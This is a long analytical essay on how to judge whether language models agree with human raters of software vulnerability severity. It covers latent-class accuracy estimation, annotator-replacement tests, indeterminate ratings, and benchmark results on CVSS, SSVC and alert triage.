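If raters' errors are independent, an evaluator can work backwards from agreement to accuracy without knowing a single correct answer. The calculation needs at least three raters. Suppose half the flaws are serious and each rater is equally accurate on serious and minor ones. For each pair of raters, define:

r = 2 × P(agree) − 1

This is 1 when the pair always agrees and 0 when it agrees half the time, as two people tossing coins would. Under these conditions it equals kappa. Substituting the agreement formula gives r = (2a − 1)(2b − 1), so each pair's r is a product of one number for each rater. Three raters give three products and three unknowns, and the solution for rater A is:

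2a − 1 = √(r_AB × r_AC ÷ r_BC)

The two experts from the earlier example agree on 68% of flaws, so their r is 0.36. The model agrees with each of them on 80%, so r is 0.60 for both pairs. For the model, √(0.60 × 0.60 ÷ 0.36) = 1, so its accuracy is 100%. For each expert, √(0.36 × 0.60 ÷ 0.60) = 0.6, so each is 80% accurate. The three agreement rates are enough to show that the model is perfect.

The estimate of the model's accuracy depends heavily on how often the experts agree with each other, so it is unreliable in small samples. With 200 flaws, the experts' observed agreement could easily be 64% or 72% instead of 68%. If the model still agreed with them 80% of the time, its estimated accuracy would be an impossible 107% with expert agreement at 64%, and 95% with expert agreement at 72%.

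The same three rates would arise if both experts were right 20% of the time and the model was always wrong, because reversing every rater's answers leaves the agreement between them unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the raters are mostly right, which is usually safe for experts.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, which handles several categories, unequal class sizes and missing ratings. It starts by guessing each item's correct answer, for example by majority vote. It uses those guesses to estimate how often each rater mistakes each category for each of the others. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

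The weighting can overturn a majority. Suppose one rater is 95% accurate, two others are 60% accurate, and serious and minor flaws are equally common. If the first rater calls a flaw serious and the other two call it minor, the relative odds are 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for serious and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for minor, so there is an 89% probability that the flaw is serious.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough if they rate two collections with different shares of positive cases. An evaluator with a model and one reviewer could use one collection where serious flaws are common and another where they are rare. Each collection supplies three independent proportions, for a total of six, and there are six unknowns: the share of serious flaws in each collection, and each rater's accuracy on serious flaws and on minor ones. The method assumes that each rater is equally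 accurate in both collections, which would be doubtful if one contained simple web plugins and the other operating-system code.

Statisticians call these latent-class methods, because they treat the correct answer as a hidden category that explains the ratings. Boguslav and Cohen suggest such a model as one possible replacement for the supposed ceiling. Artstein's *Inter-annotator Agreement* reviews similar work that uses differences between annotators to recover more accurate labels.

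### When every rater follows the same convention

All of these methods can fail badly if the raters share a convention. Suppose a convention gives the right answer on 84% of flaws, and every rater follows it 94.7% of the time. They depart from it at random, independently of each other and of whether it is right. Two raters agree when both follow the convention or both depart from it:

0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90

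Every pair therefore agrees on about 90% of flaws, and r is 0.80 for each pair. The three-rater formula gives √(0.80 × 0.80 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.894, or an accuracy of 94.7%. But a rater is really right either by following the convention when it is right or by departing from it when it is wrong:

0.84 × 0.947 + 0.16 × 0.053 ≈ 0.80

The method overstates accuracy by more than 14 points because it measures how often the raters follow the convention, and their ratings alone can't show whether the convention is correct.

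The error also changes which model looks best. The next table shows the results of applying the formula to two such experts and one of three models.

| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with each expert | Accuracy estimated by the three-rater method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the convention as often as the experts | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Always follows the convention | 84% | 95% | 100% |
| Always right | 100% | 80% | 84% |

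Here the perfect model agrees with each expert on 80% of flaws, while the experts agree with each other on 90%. Under this method, the perfect model ranks last of the three models and below both experts, who each score 95%.

Adding more raters who follow the same convention would not reveal whether the convention is wrong. Their ratings would show exactly the pattern that independent raters would produce if the convention were correct, so a latent-class method would only assign a higher probability to the convention's answers. Raters trained in a different tradition could help, because they would not share all the same mistakes. GitHub and the NVD analysts, for example, appear to apply different rules to Attack Complexity. Reviewers from a single firm are more likely to have learned the same habits, and a model trained on published scores might share them.

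A small set of flaws with known answers would expose the problem. If the experts were really 94.7% accurate, each would make about three mistakes on 50 such flaws, on average. At their true accuracy of 80%, each would make about ten.

### Tests for replacing human raters

A company that wants a model to do some of its experts' rating needs a yes-or-no decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that typically needs at least three people to rate the same 50 to 100 items. It has four steps:

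1. Leave out one rater, and compare both that rater and the model with the raters who remain. For categories, the score on each item is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer.
2. Find the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater scores at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the time and money that the model saves.
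4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

If three analysts rate a flaw High, High and Medium and the model rates it High, the model beats the third analyst because it matches both of the other analysts and the third matches neither. The model ties with each of the first two.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompting method. Results varied within a task. For images of skin lesions, for example, every model tested passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features.

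Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the raters are trusted experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The models they examined passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05. At 0.2, a model can pass even if it does at least as well as an expert on 75% of items and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%.

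Giving experts the largest allowance makes sense if the main concern is their cost, but it accepts a bigger loss of quality where human ratings are best. Calderon and colleagues say researchers can also consider the consequences of mistakes. A security team would have good reason to choose a smaller allowance for flaws that attackers might soon exploit.

A lopsided dataset can also make the test too easy. In one dataset of summaries, 89% of the majority ratings for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. A model that always answered 5 would pass by tying with the human raters so often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items from the rarer categories. Anyone evaluating severity ratings would need this correction if most of the flaws in the collection were rated High.

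The test assumes that the experts' collective answer approximates the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their test for categories always gives the majority's answer, so a model that corrects the majority can only lower its score by doing so.

In large projects, different people often rate different items, so leaving out one rater at a time isn't practical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead draws at least three human ratings for each item and replaces one of them with the model's. It then uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement within the mixed panels with agreement within the all-human panels, and repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, a model passes if the evidence shows that it increases disagreement by less than about 10%. Eighteen models tested on 20 datasets passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or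 in 95 when each model used its best prompting method.

Omar and colleagues assume that whatever the human raters share is the signal worth preserving. Their simulations support the test when raters observe a true label with independent noise, the case where agreement does track accuracy. With three or more experts who are each 80% accurate and err independently, a perfect model would easily pass both tests.

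The result is different for experts who share the convention from the last example. The figures below are for panels of three such experts, who have an alpha of about 0.80 with each other, on the assumption that half the flaws are labelled serious under the convention.

| Model | True accuracy | Share of flaws where it does at least as well as the left-out expert | Alpha of the mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
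| Follows the convention as often as the experts | 80% | 95% | 0.80 |
| Always follows the convention | 84% | Over 99% | 0.86 |
| Always right | 100% | 86% | 0.67 |

The perfect model would fail the test by Omar and colleagues, because alpha falls by 0.13 and the margin is only about 0.02. It could still pass the alternative annotator test. Each left-out expert does at least as well as the perfect model on 96% of flaws, which is ten points above the model's own share, and the test allows a gap of 20 points for experts. But Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing models by the share in the third column, and an evaluator who did that would rank both of the less accurate models above the perfect one.

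Another recent procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, checks whether mixed panels and human panels are statistically equivalent. Omar and colleagues point out that such a test can reject a model for raising agreement. A perfect model could therefore fail it even when the experts' errors are independent.

Neither of the main datasets on severity suits these tests. Anthropic's November grid has only one firm's rating for each finding. The CVSS survey has almost a hundred raters for each flaw, but only eight flaws. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, but the survey's chance-corrected agreement was 0.07 or lower. Calderon and colleagues offer a version for a single trusted expert, which tests whether the model matches that expert better than less qualified people do. This version treats the expert as correct, so a model that copied the expert's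 mistakes would score better than one that avoided them.

### Flaws with more than one defensible rating

So far, each flaw has had one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a careful rater could consider several answers reasonable. Most evaluations still make raters choose one. If a person and a model both consider Medium and High reasonable but choose differently, the evaluator records a disagreement even though both assess the flaw the same way.

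Suppose that Medium and High are both defensible ratings for 40 of 100 flaws, and that the reviewer always chooses High for those. The other 60 have one right answer, which the reviewer always gives. One model gets all 60 right but rates the other 40 Medium, so it agrees with the reviewer on 60 flaws. A second model rates the 40 High but gets 15 of the 60 wrong, so it agrees on 85. The second model's agreement rate is 25 points higher, even though it gives 15 wrong ratings and the first gives none.

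Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for a "response set", which lists every answer they consider reasonable. They compared this with the usual practice of asking for a single answer, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Models chosen for their agreement with single answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. Performance here means how well a model reproduces people's judgments, since there was no independent truth to compare with.

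An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explains in more detail how a person arrives at a single answer. A rater has a stable set of answers they would endorse if they worked carefully. Lapses of attention can change that set, and the rater must then choose one answer from the result. Raters with very different opinions can therefore give the same single answers.

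In the CVSS survey, 57 of 97 participants chose Required for User Interaction on the stored cross-site scripting flaw, and the other 40 chose None. Perhaps each participant thought only their own choice was reasonable. Or perhaps all 97 considered both reasonable, and 57 happened to choose Required. We would need the participants' response sets to know which is true.

The paper recovers the opinions behind single answers by assuming that all raters who consider the same set of answers reasonable for an item are equally likely to make a slip, and that they choose from the set in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for severity, because one organisation may tell its analysts to choose the worst case and another may leave the choice to them. Collecting response sets directly avoids guessing how people choose, but it does not correct a shared error. If every reviewer believes that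 High is the only reasonable rating for a flaw that is really Medium, a model that answers Medium will still be marked wrong.

An evaluator also has to decide which disagreements are between defensible answers. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the rater lacks context, from vagueness, where the concept is poorly defined. A bug report that omits a login requirement is ambiguous about Privileges Required. Both None and Low are reasonable readings of the report, but only Low is true of the software, so a model that also reads the code should not get credit for None. CVSS rates a partial data leak High if its impact is "serious". That term is vague, and more information about the flaw may not settle the rating.

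In other cases, the documentation gives an answer. FIRST's published examples set User Interaction to Required for stored cross-site scripting, so the 40 participants who chose None were wrong under the official rules, even if their reading of the definition was reasonable. An evaluator testing whether a model follows CVSS should accept only Required. Accepting both answers would make sense for a different purpose, such as checking whether a competent analyst might give the same ratings as the model.

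## How closely do language models match human severity scores?

Feng and colleagues found that the best prompted models chose the agreed severity level for 119 of 240 bug bounty reports, or 49.58%. Answering Medium every time would have matched 94 reports, or 39.17%. In a much larger test on short vulnerability descriptions, GPT-5 matched human scorers on about 79% of individual CVSS metrics. The gap between the two results is smaller than it appears, because a model can get most of a flaw's eight metrics right and still get the severity level wrong.

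### Eight models and 240 bug bounty reports

The eight models included GPT-4o, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and four small models that a vendor could run on its own computers. Feng and colleagues tried up to four prompting styles with each: a plain request for a score, a request with step-by-step instructions, and each of these with one worked example added. The best result was a tie between GPT-4o, given the instructions without the example, and LLaMA-3.1-405B, given both.

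The prompt made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, which ranged from 44.58% to 49.58%. With 240 reports, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The small models improved a lot when the prompt included an example, but mainly because they stopped giving unusable answers. Without an example, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to score 70 reports and Mistral-7B answered a different question 116 times. On the plain request, LLaMA-3.1-8B was right on 19% of all reports, or 35% of those for which it gave a usable answer.

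Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) the four small models on about 4,000 other reports with known scores. Qwen2.5-7B did best, at 56.25%. That is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the training settings by checking results on the same 240 reports.

The models beat a constant answer by ten points, which is a poor result, but the professionals in the 2020–21 CVSS survey did not clearly do better. Their ratings matched the published level 55% of the time, while always answering High would have matched it 50% of the time. However, the survey used unusually contentious flaws, so the models may have had the easier task.

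### Overrated reports and missing Lows

Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45.4% of reports too high, and the worst did so on 91.0%. These counts include errors as small as a tenth of a point. The tendency to overrate was much stronger in some combinations than in others. One combination scored 47.9% of reports too low, so it overrated at most 52.1%.

Many of the errors were large. The lowest average error was 1.58 points, and every set-up missed by more than three points on at least 14.6% of reports. Between 5% and 42% of predictions were at least two severity levels away from the agreed level.

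Models were worst at rating minor flaws. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports, and none correctly rated the single None report. Each model rated at most ten reports Low and between 75 and 123 High, while the correct counts were 25 and 77.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a low score is harder to justify than a high one. A High rating needs one plausible way to do serious harm, whereas a Low rating needs grounds for believing that no worse attack exists, which reports rarely contain. This would also explain why accuracy varied with the type of flaw. Across all the set-ups, including the fine-tuned models, median accuracy was 62.5% for access control flaws but only 28.6% for flaws that let users upload dangerous files. The severity of an upload flaw depends on whether the server will run the file, and that information may be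 missing from the report. But most types had fewer than 20 reports, so small differences in accuracy between them mean little.

A vendor using a model that overstates severity would struggle to pick out the reports that can wait. Anthropic's Mythos Preview also tended to overstate it, although it worked from source code instead of a researcher's account.

### Three ways to misread a report

To find out why the models made errors, Feng and colleagues studied the models' reasoning on four reports and tested one recurring error on an example from the CVSS specification. They identified three types of error but have not counted how often each occurs across the benchmark.

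Models sometimes score possible harm as actual harm. One researcher reported a path traversal flaw that let an attacker overwrite files outside the intended folder, and added that an attacker could use it to plant login keys or a script that gives remote control. The agreed rating for Confidentiality was None, because the flaw itself reveals no data. Every usable model rating was High. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was that overwriting files could let an attacker run code, which could then expose data.

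That reasoning is plausible, since planting a key is an obvious next step for someone who can overwrite files, and CVSS scorers are supposed to rate the reasonable final outcome. But the NVD and Huntr published the same score for this flaw, which somewhat supports the milder reading.

Models also score large harm as a change of Scope. In the specification's example, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. Scope is Unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same security authority. All eight models answered Changed. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the attack crossed from the application into the operating system. Most participants in the CVSS survey made the opposite error, choosing Unchanged for both cross-site scripting flaws.

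The remaining error is assuming the worst case when facts are missing. One report described a flaw in a library, which is code that other programs use, but left out where those programs get their input. Attack Vector could therefore be Network or Local. Model outputs often described a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher severity. GPT-4o's output explicitly called this approach conservative.

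Feng and colleagues count it as an error when a model assumes the worst about missing information, because they read CVSS as a rating of only what the evidence supports. However, the NVD's staff make the same assumption, and FIRST's user guide recommends scoring libraries for a "reasonable worst case". A model that assumes the worst can therefore match the NVD's scores while disagreeing with Huntr's.

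### Four reports, two newer models and two sets of labels

In a small follow-up, Feng and colleagues gave four Huntr reports to two newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5 had no tools, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification. Both models scored the original reports and rewritten versions that separated the researcher's claims from what the test attack had shown.

All four flaws also had NVD scores, which differed from Huntr's on three of them.

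| Flaw | Huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Same score as the NVD | Same score as Huntr |
| Command injection | 9.3 Critical | 8.8 High |
| Code injection | 9.4 Critical | 9.8 Critical |
| E-mail address change without a password | 8.1 High | 3.5 Low |

Opus 5.5 reasoned from the original report of the e-mail flaw that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, which the researcher had not claimed. It scored the flaw 6.1 from that report and 4.2 from the rewritten one. Both scores are Medium, which matches neither the NVD's level nor Huntr's, so an evaluator comparing levels would mark both wrong. The new format moved Opus's score closer to the NVD's (from 2.6 points away to 0.7) but further from Huntr's (from 2.0 to 3.9), so whether it made the model more accurate depends on which label is correct.

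On the code injection flaw, rewriting moved Opus's score further from both labels, from 9.8, which matched the NVD's score, to 7.8. The rewritten version described the program that calls the library as local, whereas the NVD had assumed the program was reachable over a network.

The newer models avoided some of the old mistakes. Opus calculated every score correctly, and a current frontier model gave the right answer on the Word example, though it may have remembered it from the specification. Both Claude models could also mark a metric as undetermined, and did so for Attack Vector and Privileges Required on all three library flaws. This is more useful to a vendor than a guess, because it shows which facts someone needs to check. The follow-up used only four reports and gave tools to only one model, so it cannot show how much more accurate newer models are.

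### Do newer models agree more with people?

Feng and colleagues doubt that stronger models would make their findings obsolete, because accuracy in their main test did not rise with capability. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, never exceeded 45.42%. But their eight models are all old by late 2026, and other work shows newer models doing better. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short descriptions and found that GPT-4o matched 73.04% of metric values and GPT-5 matched 78.99%.

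Newer models are not always better, however. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose models on 851 reports written before the NVD had scored the flaws. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest average error, 1.31 points. Newer models did worse, including Grok-4-fast at 1.38, Llama-4-scout at 1.62 and Qwen3.5 at 1.73. None of these was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence about frontier models.

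Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, also found that generally more capable models did not always score better. They tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on full vulnerability reports, with the official definition of each metric in the prompt. Without worked examples, Llama did about as well as the two stronger models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference or slightly lowered performance. All three models did much worse than an existing classifier trained on past scores, so Pan and colleagues concluded that the models understood the reports but lacked the knowledge to assess them. Training on past scores can supply that knowledge, but a model can also pick up the scorers' habits from it.

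The highest agreement involving frontier models is in Anthropic's November figures, where Claude and outside security firms chose the same severity level for 88% of findings. We can't attribute the whole gap between 88% and 50% to better models, because Claude had the source code and the findings were not a random sample. Running the same Claude models on the 240 Huntr reports would separate the model's effect from these differences. Feng and colleagues plan to test frontier models systematically once they have funding.

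### Single metrics and whole levels

Jafarikhah and colleagues used more than 31,000 CVEs from 2019 onwards. For each CVE, the models received only a written description, typically about 270 characters long, and two worked examples. The table compares GPT-5 with a program that always gives the most common value. The last column shows GPT-5's improvement over that program as a share of the largest possible improvement.

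| Metric | GPT-5 | Most common value | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 88.0% | 72.7% | 56% |
| Attack Complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% | 5% |
| Privileges Required | 71.6% | 49.5% | 44% |
| User Interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% | 70% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% | 27% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% | 56% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% | 65% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% | 47% |
| Average | 79.0% | 57.4% | 51% |

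Accuracy on Attack Complexity is among the highest, but GPT-5 barely improved on always answering Low. Its performance on Integrity is more impressive, though its accuracy there is lower. On the Huntr reports, the best prompted models closed only 17% of the gap for severity levels.

GPT-5 averaged 79% per metric, but it might get the severity level right only about half the time. GitHub and the NVD agreed on 56% of levels in June, and their match rate per metric was slightly higher than GPT-5's. If GPT-5's errors on the eight metrics were independent, all eight would match for only about 15% of flaws. Errors probably cluster on the harder flaws, which would raise that share, and some wrong vectors still give the right level.

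The six models in this study often made the same mistakes. All of them gave the wrong value for Availability on 28.7% of CVEs. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained a second program to combine the six answers, but it only raised average accuracy on a held-out sample from 78.55% with GPT-5 alone to 79.54%. They blame CVE descriptions that leave out facts such as the privileges an attacker needs.

Faulty labels could also make every model appear wrong at once. The labels came from the CVE List, which includes scores from many organisations, and the study treated all of them as correct. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) looked for bad labels in eight cybersecurity benchmarks by flagging questions where most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker examined 998 of these questions and judged the key wrong in 238 and right in 653.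 Disagreement by most models is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but on these benchmarks the key was usually right. The questions covered cybersecurity in general, so the proportion of wrong labels may differ for severity scores.

Berriche and colleagues also found that technical details of a test can affect scores more than differences between models do. One benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut off the model Qwen3.6 before it answered. Fixing this and allowing enough room for its reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. A small difference between two published accuracy figures may therefore come from the test setup rather than the models' judgment.

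### What the model gets to read

A full report contains more facts than a short description, but it can also mislead, because the researcher who wrote it may dwell on what an attacker could do next. A CVE description is already condensed to the main facts. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on such descriptions produced 69.6% accuracy on severity levels. The best fine-tuned model on Huntr reports reached 56.25%.

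Ma and colleagues measured the effect of the text more directly. They trained a small language model on NVD descriptions, and its average error was 0.89 points on those descriptions and 1.31 on early reports. Much of this increase may come from unfamiliar writing rather than missing facts, because a model of the same design trained on early reports had an error of only 0.88. An evaluator who tests a model on polished descriptions could greatly overestimate how well it will do on the reports that vendors receive.

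Full reports also lack some facts. Pan and colleagues describe a flaw that changed folder permissions when files synchronised. The report alone doesn't show whether an attacker would need to be on the same machine or a nearby network, or could attack from anywhere on the internet. A scorer who knows that the software is Nextcloud's desktop client, which shares files through a cloud service, can tell that the right value is Network. Many systems also discard evidence in the reports, such as the screenshots included in 24% of the 6,446 reports in Pan and colleagues' collection.

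Source code has similar gaps if the model sees only part of it. *CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2020-21050, a flaw in a function that decodes GIF images. Nothing in the function shows where the bytes it processes come from, so a scorer might assume a local file. Elsewhere in the project, another function can load images over the internet, which supports the NVD's choice of Network. Jiang and colleagues built a system that searches the whole project for such evidence and summarises it for each metric. It improved accuracy by 14.4% over the best method they compared it with.

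This helps explain the weak results in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from William & Mary, Cisco and Microsoft. They asked models to predict CVSS scores from C and C++ snippets of 50 to 300 characters. They call it an industrial case study, but the models saw only public data. The researchers used private company data to check that the public data's scores had a similar distribution.

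Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues reported the mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging and so gives extra weight to large ones. GPT-4o-mini's lowest error was 3.08. The correct scores in that sample had a standard deviation of 1.79, so always answering with their average would have given an error of 1.79², or about 3.20, which is barely worse than GPT-4o-mini's. They conclude that CodeLlama2-7B, a small model that companies can run themselves, approximates the best cloud performance. But its lowest error in the main comparison was 5.86, nearly twice GPT-4o-mini's and far worse than always answering with the average.

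GPT-4o-mini also almost never rated a snippet Critical, even when that was the correct level. Language models therefore do not always overrate severity. The same kind of model may underrate a serious flaw when given a few lines of code without a description of what an attacker could do.

### Choosing an action instead of a score

Models have also had trouble with SSVC, a decision tree that recommends how urgently to respond to a flaw. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested four inexpensive models on 384 vulnerabilities, using twelve prompting styles. The models answered four questions about each flaw: whether attackers were already using it, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it could do, and how much it could harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. A program then applied the tree to the answers to select one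 of four actions, ranging from Track (keep watching) to Act (fix immediately).

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had published answers to the first three questions. The answer to the fourth depends on the organisation, so Al Haddad and colleagues invented three organisations: a power plant (high stakes), a supermarket (medium) and a leisure centre (low). Agreement on that question shows whether a model shares the researchers' view of these examples, not whether it would agree with an organisation's own staff.

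In the power plant scenario, unweighted kappa between the models' actions and the reference actions was only 0.06 to 0.10. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, only DeepSeek R1 reached "fair" agreement. Its recommendations were often wrong, but usually off by one step. All four models overrated urgency more often than they underrated it.

Gemini Flash 1.5 had the highest unweighted kappa, and across the whole study it was the only model to choose the correct action more than half the time. But its kappa was low, partly because most of the reference actions were Track. Gemini underrated urgency more often than the other models. A security team might reasonably prefer a model with a lower match rate if it missed fewer urgent flaws.

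All four models were old or inexpensive, so these results do not show how well current models perform. As with CVSS vectors, an evaluator also needs to compare the individual answers, because a wrong answer does not always change the recommended action.

### Security alerts

In alert triage, a related task, analysts decide whether an automatic warning about suspicious activity deserves investigation. Evaluators can take the answer key from analysts' past decisions or from records of real or staged attacks, so agreement can mean either matching analysts' judgment or correctly identifying attacks.

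*CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that learns to imitate analysts. It closes alerts that the analysts would probably dismiss and passes on the ones they would probably escalate. If the analysts regularly dismissed signs of a certain attack, a system that imitated them perfectly would dismiss those signs too.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH, in which a model starts with one alert and searches the surrounding security logs for evidence before deciding whether to escalate. The data include annotations of the attacks that took place, so a model can get credit for spotting something an analyst might have missed. Most CVSS metrics have no equivalent record to check scores against.

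Even with such records, people can disagree about which alerts are worth an analyst's time. *REFINE* (2026) cites interviews that found disagreements between security team managers and their analysts, and argues that the criteria for escalating an alert change over time. A model could match last year's decisions and still be wrong under this year's policy, so an evaluator would need to know who made each decision and which rules applied at the time. *REFINE* also cites research showing that analysts mainly use language models to understand alerts, but make the decisions themselves. For that use, an explanation that helps the analyst decide correctly matters more than a verdict that matches the analyst's.

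## Do models learn severity, or how raters score?

A model that often matches the NVD's scores may have learned to work out what an attacker could do with a flaw, or only which scores analysts usually give to descriptions that contain certain words. Analysts' habits usually lead to reasonable scores, so both kinds of learning produce the same answer on most flaws, and an agreement rate doesn't show which kind the model has learned.

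Learning severity and learning how raters score lead to different answers when raters' habits conflict with the facts. RoboDK, a program for simulating industrial robots, had a heap-based buffer overflow (CVE-2024-0257), meaning it wrote more data into a block of memory than the block could hold. Attackers can often use such flaws to run their own code, so raters often choose High for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. But the description of this flaw mentioned only a possible crash, and the NVD scored it 3.3, Low. If a crash is the worst that can happen, a model that has learned severity should rate the harm to confidentiality and integrity None, while one that has learned how raters usually respond to the words "buffer overflow" should rate both High.

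Dixit, Dong and Li report this case in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*. They trained four systems on NVD labels, and all four predicted High for both metrics. The systems also predicted High for integrity on CVE-2024-0741, a Firefox flaw whose description mentions memory corruption and a "potentially exploitable crash". The NVD label was None. Here the systems may well be right, since an attacker who can exploit memory corruption can usually do more than crash a program. The evaluation counted the answers on both flaws as errors, although the same tendency to predict High may have produced a wrong answer on the first flaw and a right one on the second.

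### What a small model learned from NVD labels

Dixit and colleagues used 40,436 CVEs from 2022 and 2023 for training and 36,325 from 2024 for testing. They compared Phi-3.5-mini, a language model small enough to run on a laptop, with a simple statistical method that counts words and word pairs in each CVE's description and learns how strongly each one predicts each label. The results below come from a sample of 2,000 test CVEs, because Phi was slow without fine-tuning.

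| System | Correct severity level | Average score error | All eight metrics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering Medium | 47.5% | – | – |
| Word-frequency method | 65.3% | 0.99 | 42.2% |
| Phi without fine-tuning, as written | 20.8% | 1.58 | 2.4% |
| Phi without fine-tuning, computed from its vector | 43.5% | 2.08 | 2.4% |
| Phi after fine-tuning | 69.6% | 0.87 | 48.0% |

Without fine-tuning, Phi's written score matched the score computed from its own vector in only 3.4% of cases. Yet the written scores were closer to the NVD's than the computed ones. This could be imitation. Phi may have been trained on many published CVEs and learned roughly what score such a description receives, without being able to choose the metrics that justify it.

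Other details in the study make that explanation doubtful. If every flaw in the sample had a score in the middle of its severity level, always answering 7.0 would give an average error of about 1.5, so Phi's 1.58 does not show that it had learned anything about individual flaws. One kind of mistake may also make the computed scores look worse than they should. Only 1,787 of the 2,000 vectors gave a level between Low and Critical. Most of the other 213 probably listed no harm on any of the three impact metrics, which makes the score 0. If so, those vectors alone could explain the gap between 2.08 and 1.58.

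Phi's written severity labels also suggest that it had not learned to imitate the analysts. It labeled 62.4% of the flaws Critical, compared with 13.3% in the NVD, and only 9 flaws Medium, compared with 951 in the NVD. The mismatch between vectors and scores shows that Phi did not calculate its scores from its vectors, but it doesn't show where the scores came from.

Fine-tuning is better evidence that models learn from raters. Two and a half hours of it raised Phi's accuracy on individual metrics from 60.5% to 87.5%. The training data contained only descriptions and the NVD's labels for them, so the improvement came from learning how the NVD labels descriptions. Some of what Phi learned could still be genuine skill. The prompt used without fine-tuning listed the permitted values but did not define them, so the examples could have taught Phi what the metrics mean as well as how NVD analysts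 tend to apply them.

On the full test set, the word-frequency method gave the correct severity level for 67.1% of CVEs, compared with 69.9% for the fine-tuned model and 48.6% for always answering Medium. Counting words therefore achieved 87% of the fine-tuned model's improvement over a constant answer. The method cannot reason about an attack, though it can use words that state relevant facts, such as "unauthenticated". Because it scores nearly as well as the fine-tuned model, this test gives a model little opportunity to show that it understands more.

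The fine-tuned model also exaggerated some of the NVD's patterns. It gave 20.0% of flaws a score of 9.8, almost twice the NVD's 10.5%. It rated harm to availability Low for 0.2% of flaws, compared with the NVD's 9.0%. A system that always chooses the most likely label for a given wording tends to do this because it rarely chooses uncommon labels.

Wording matters most when a description gives few details about the flaw. The description of CVE-2024-0057 is only a list of Microsoft products followed by "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability". A model can score it only by relying on how raters usually score such flaws. The fine-tuned model predicted the correct severity level for 61.7% of the shortest quarter of descriptions and 74.4% of the second-longest quarter.

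### Different systems, the same mistakes

Dixit and colleagues' figures show that the fine-tuned model and the word-frequency method err mostly on the same CVEs, although the researchers write that the two err mostly on different ones. The fine-tuned model gave the wrong severity level for 30.1% of CVEs and the word-frequency method for 32.8%. Both were wrong on 24.2% of CVEs, which is four fifths of the fine-tuned model's errors. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10%.

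General-purpose models with no specific training on NVD labels also share many of their errors. All six models in Jafarikhah and colleagues' study were wrong about Availability on the same 28.7% of CVEs, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected if their errors were independent. These shared errors make up nine tenths of the errors by GPT-5, the most accurate of the six. The paper's shared-error figure for Attack Complexity must be wrong, because it is higher than GPT-5's total error rate, so the Availability figure also needs some caution.

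If all the models had learned the same scoring habits, they would make the same mistakes. Jafarikhah and colleagues instead attribute the shared mistakes to vague descriptions, which force every model to guess at missing facts, and the models may guess alike. They found almost no relationship between accuracy and a description's length, its information content or the number of products and organisations it names. This is only weak evidence against their explanation, because a long description can still omit a fact the models need. A better test would add the missing facts and count how many of the shared mistakes disappear.

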